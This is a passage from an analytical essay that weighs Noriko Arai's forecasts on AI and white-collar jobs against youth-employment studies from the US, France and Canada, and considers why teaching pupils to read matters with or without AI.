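Findings from three countries differ on whether AI has begun to reduce young people's employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found in "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young..." that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the United States in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A job is "exposed" if AI could do many of its tasks.

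"Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people" (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, though total employment had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. "StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline" (Head Topics, November 2026) reports that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

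These results could all be correct, since the countries differ and an employment gap is a different measure from a fall in hiring. A company that stops recruiting juniors but keeps its existing staff would produce the French pattern. But none of the three studies found anything close to the loss of half of white-collar jobs. With about three years left before 2030, Arai's forecast looks too high if it means that half of the workers will lose their jobs, but more plausible if it means that AI will be able to do half of the work. At Google DeepMind, for example, AI wrote most of the code, but people were still involved in most code changes.

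The studies don't test step 5, because they compare occupations and age groups, not good and bad readers. To test it, researchers would have to follow people with known reading scores and see who finds new work after losing a job to AI. The evidence from workplaces is much weaker. The company brochure *リーディングスキルテスト（RST）のご案内* ("A Guide to the Reading Skill Test") claims that scores correlate considerably with productivity, but cites only interviews. It comes from the Research Institute of Science for Education, which Arai heads and which provides the test.

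### Whether the concern about schools depends on AI

A pupil who can't tell whether the shogunate gave an order or received one will have trouble learning history from a textbook, regardless of what machines can do. The case for teaching such pupils to read therefore doesn't depend on the claim that AI can't understand meaning. It doesn't depend on the forecast about jobs either, because being able to read a lease or the instructions for a medicine is useful to people in any occupation.

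Arai's reasons for valuing reading have changed. In 2017 she and Ozaki valued it as something that people could do and machines couldn't. In her 2024 slides, she recommends it because people have to notice when generative AI is wrong. The newer reason is stronger because it would apply even if machines read better than most people, as long as they sometimes made mistakes. Even when a language model explains a difficult passage in simpler words, a pupil who mixes up who did what can misread the explanation too.

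Some of Arai's recommendations depend on what machines will be able to do. Arai and Ozaki wanted at least 80% of pupils to leave junior high school able to read a junior high school textbook or a newspaper comfortably. To make time for reading, they suggested reconsidering plans to teach more English and programming, because they thought teaching these to pupils who read so badly was impossible and pointless. The low reading scores support teaching reading first. How much English or programming pupils should learn afterwards depends partly on how well AI translates and writes code, and on whether employers will still pay people for that work.
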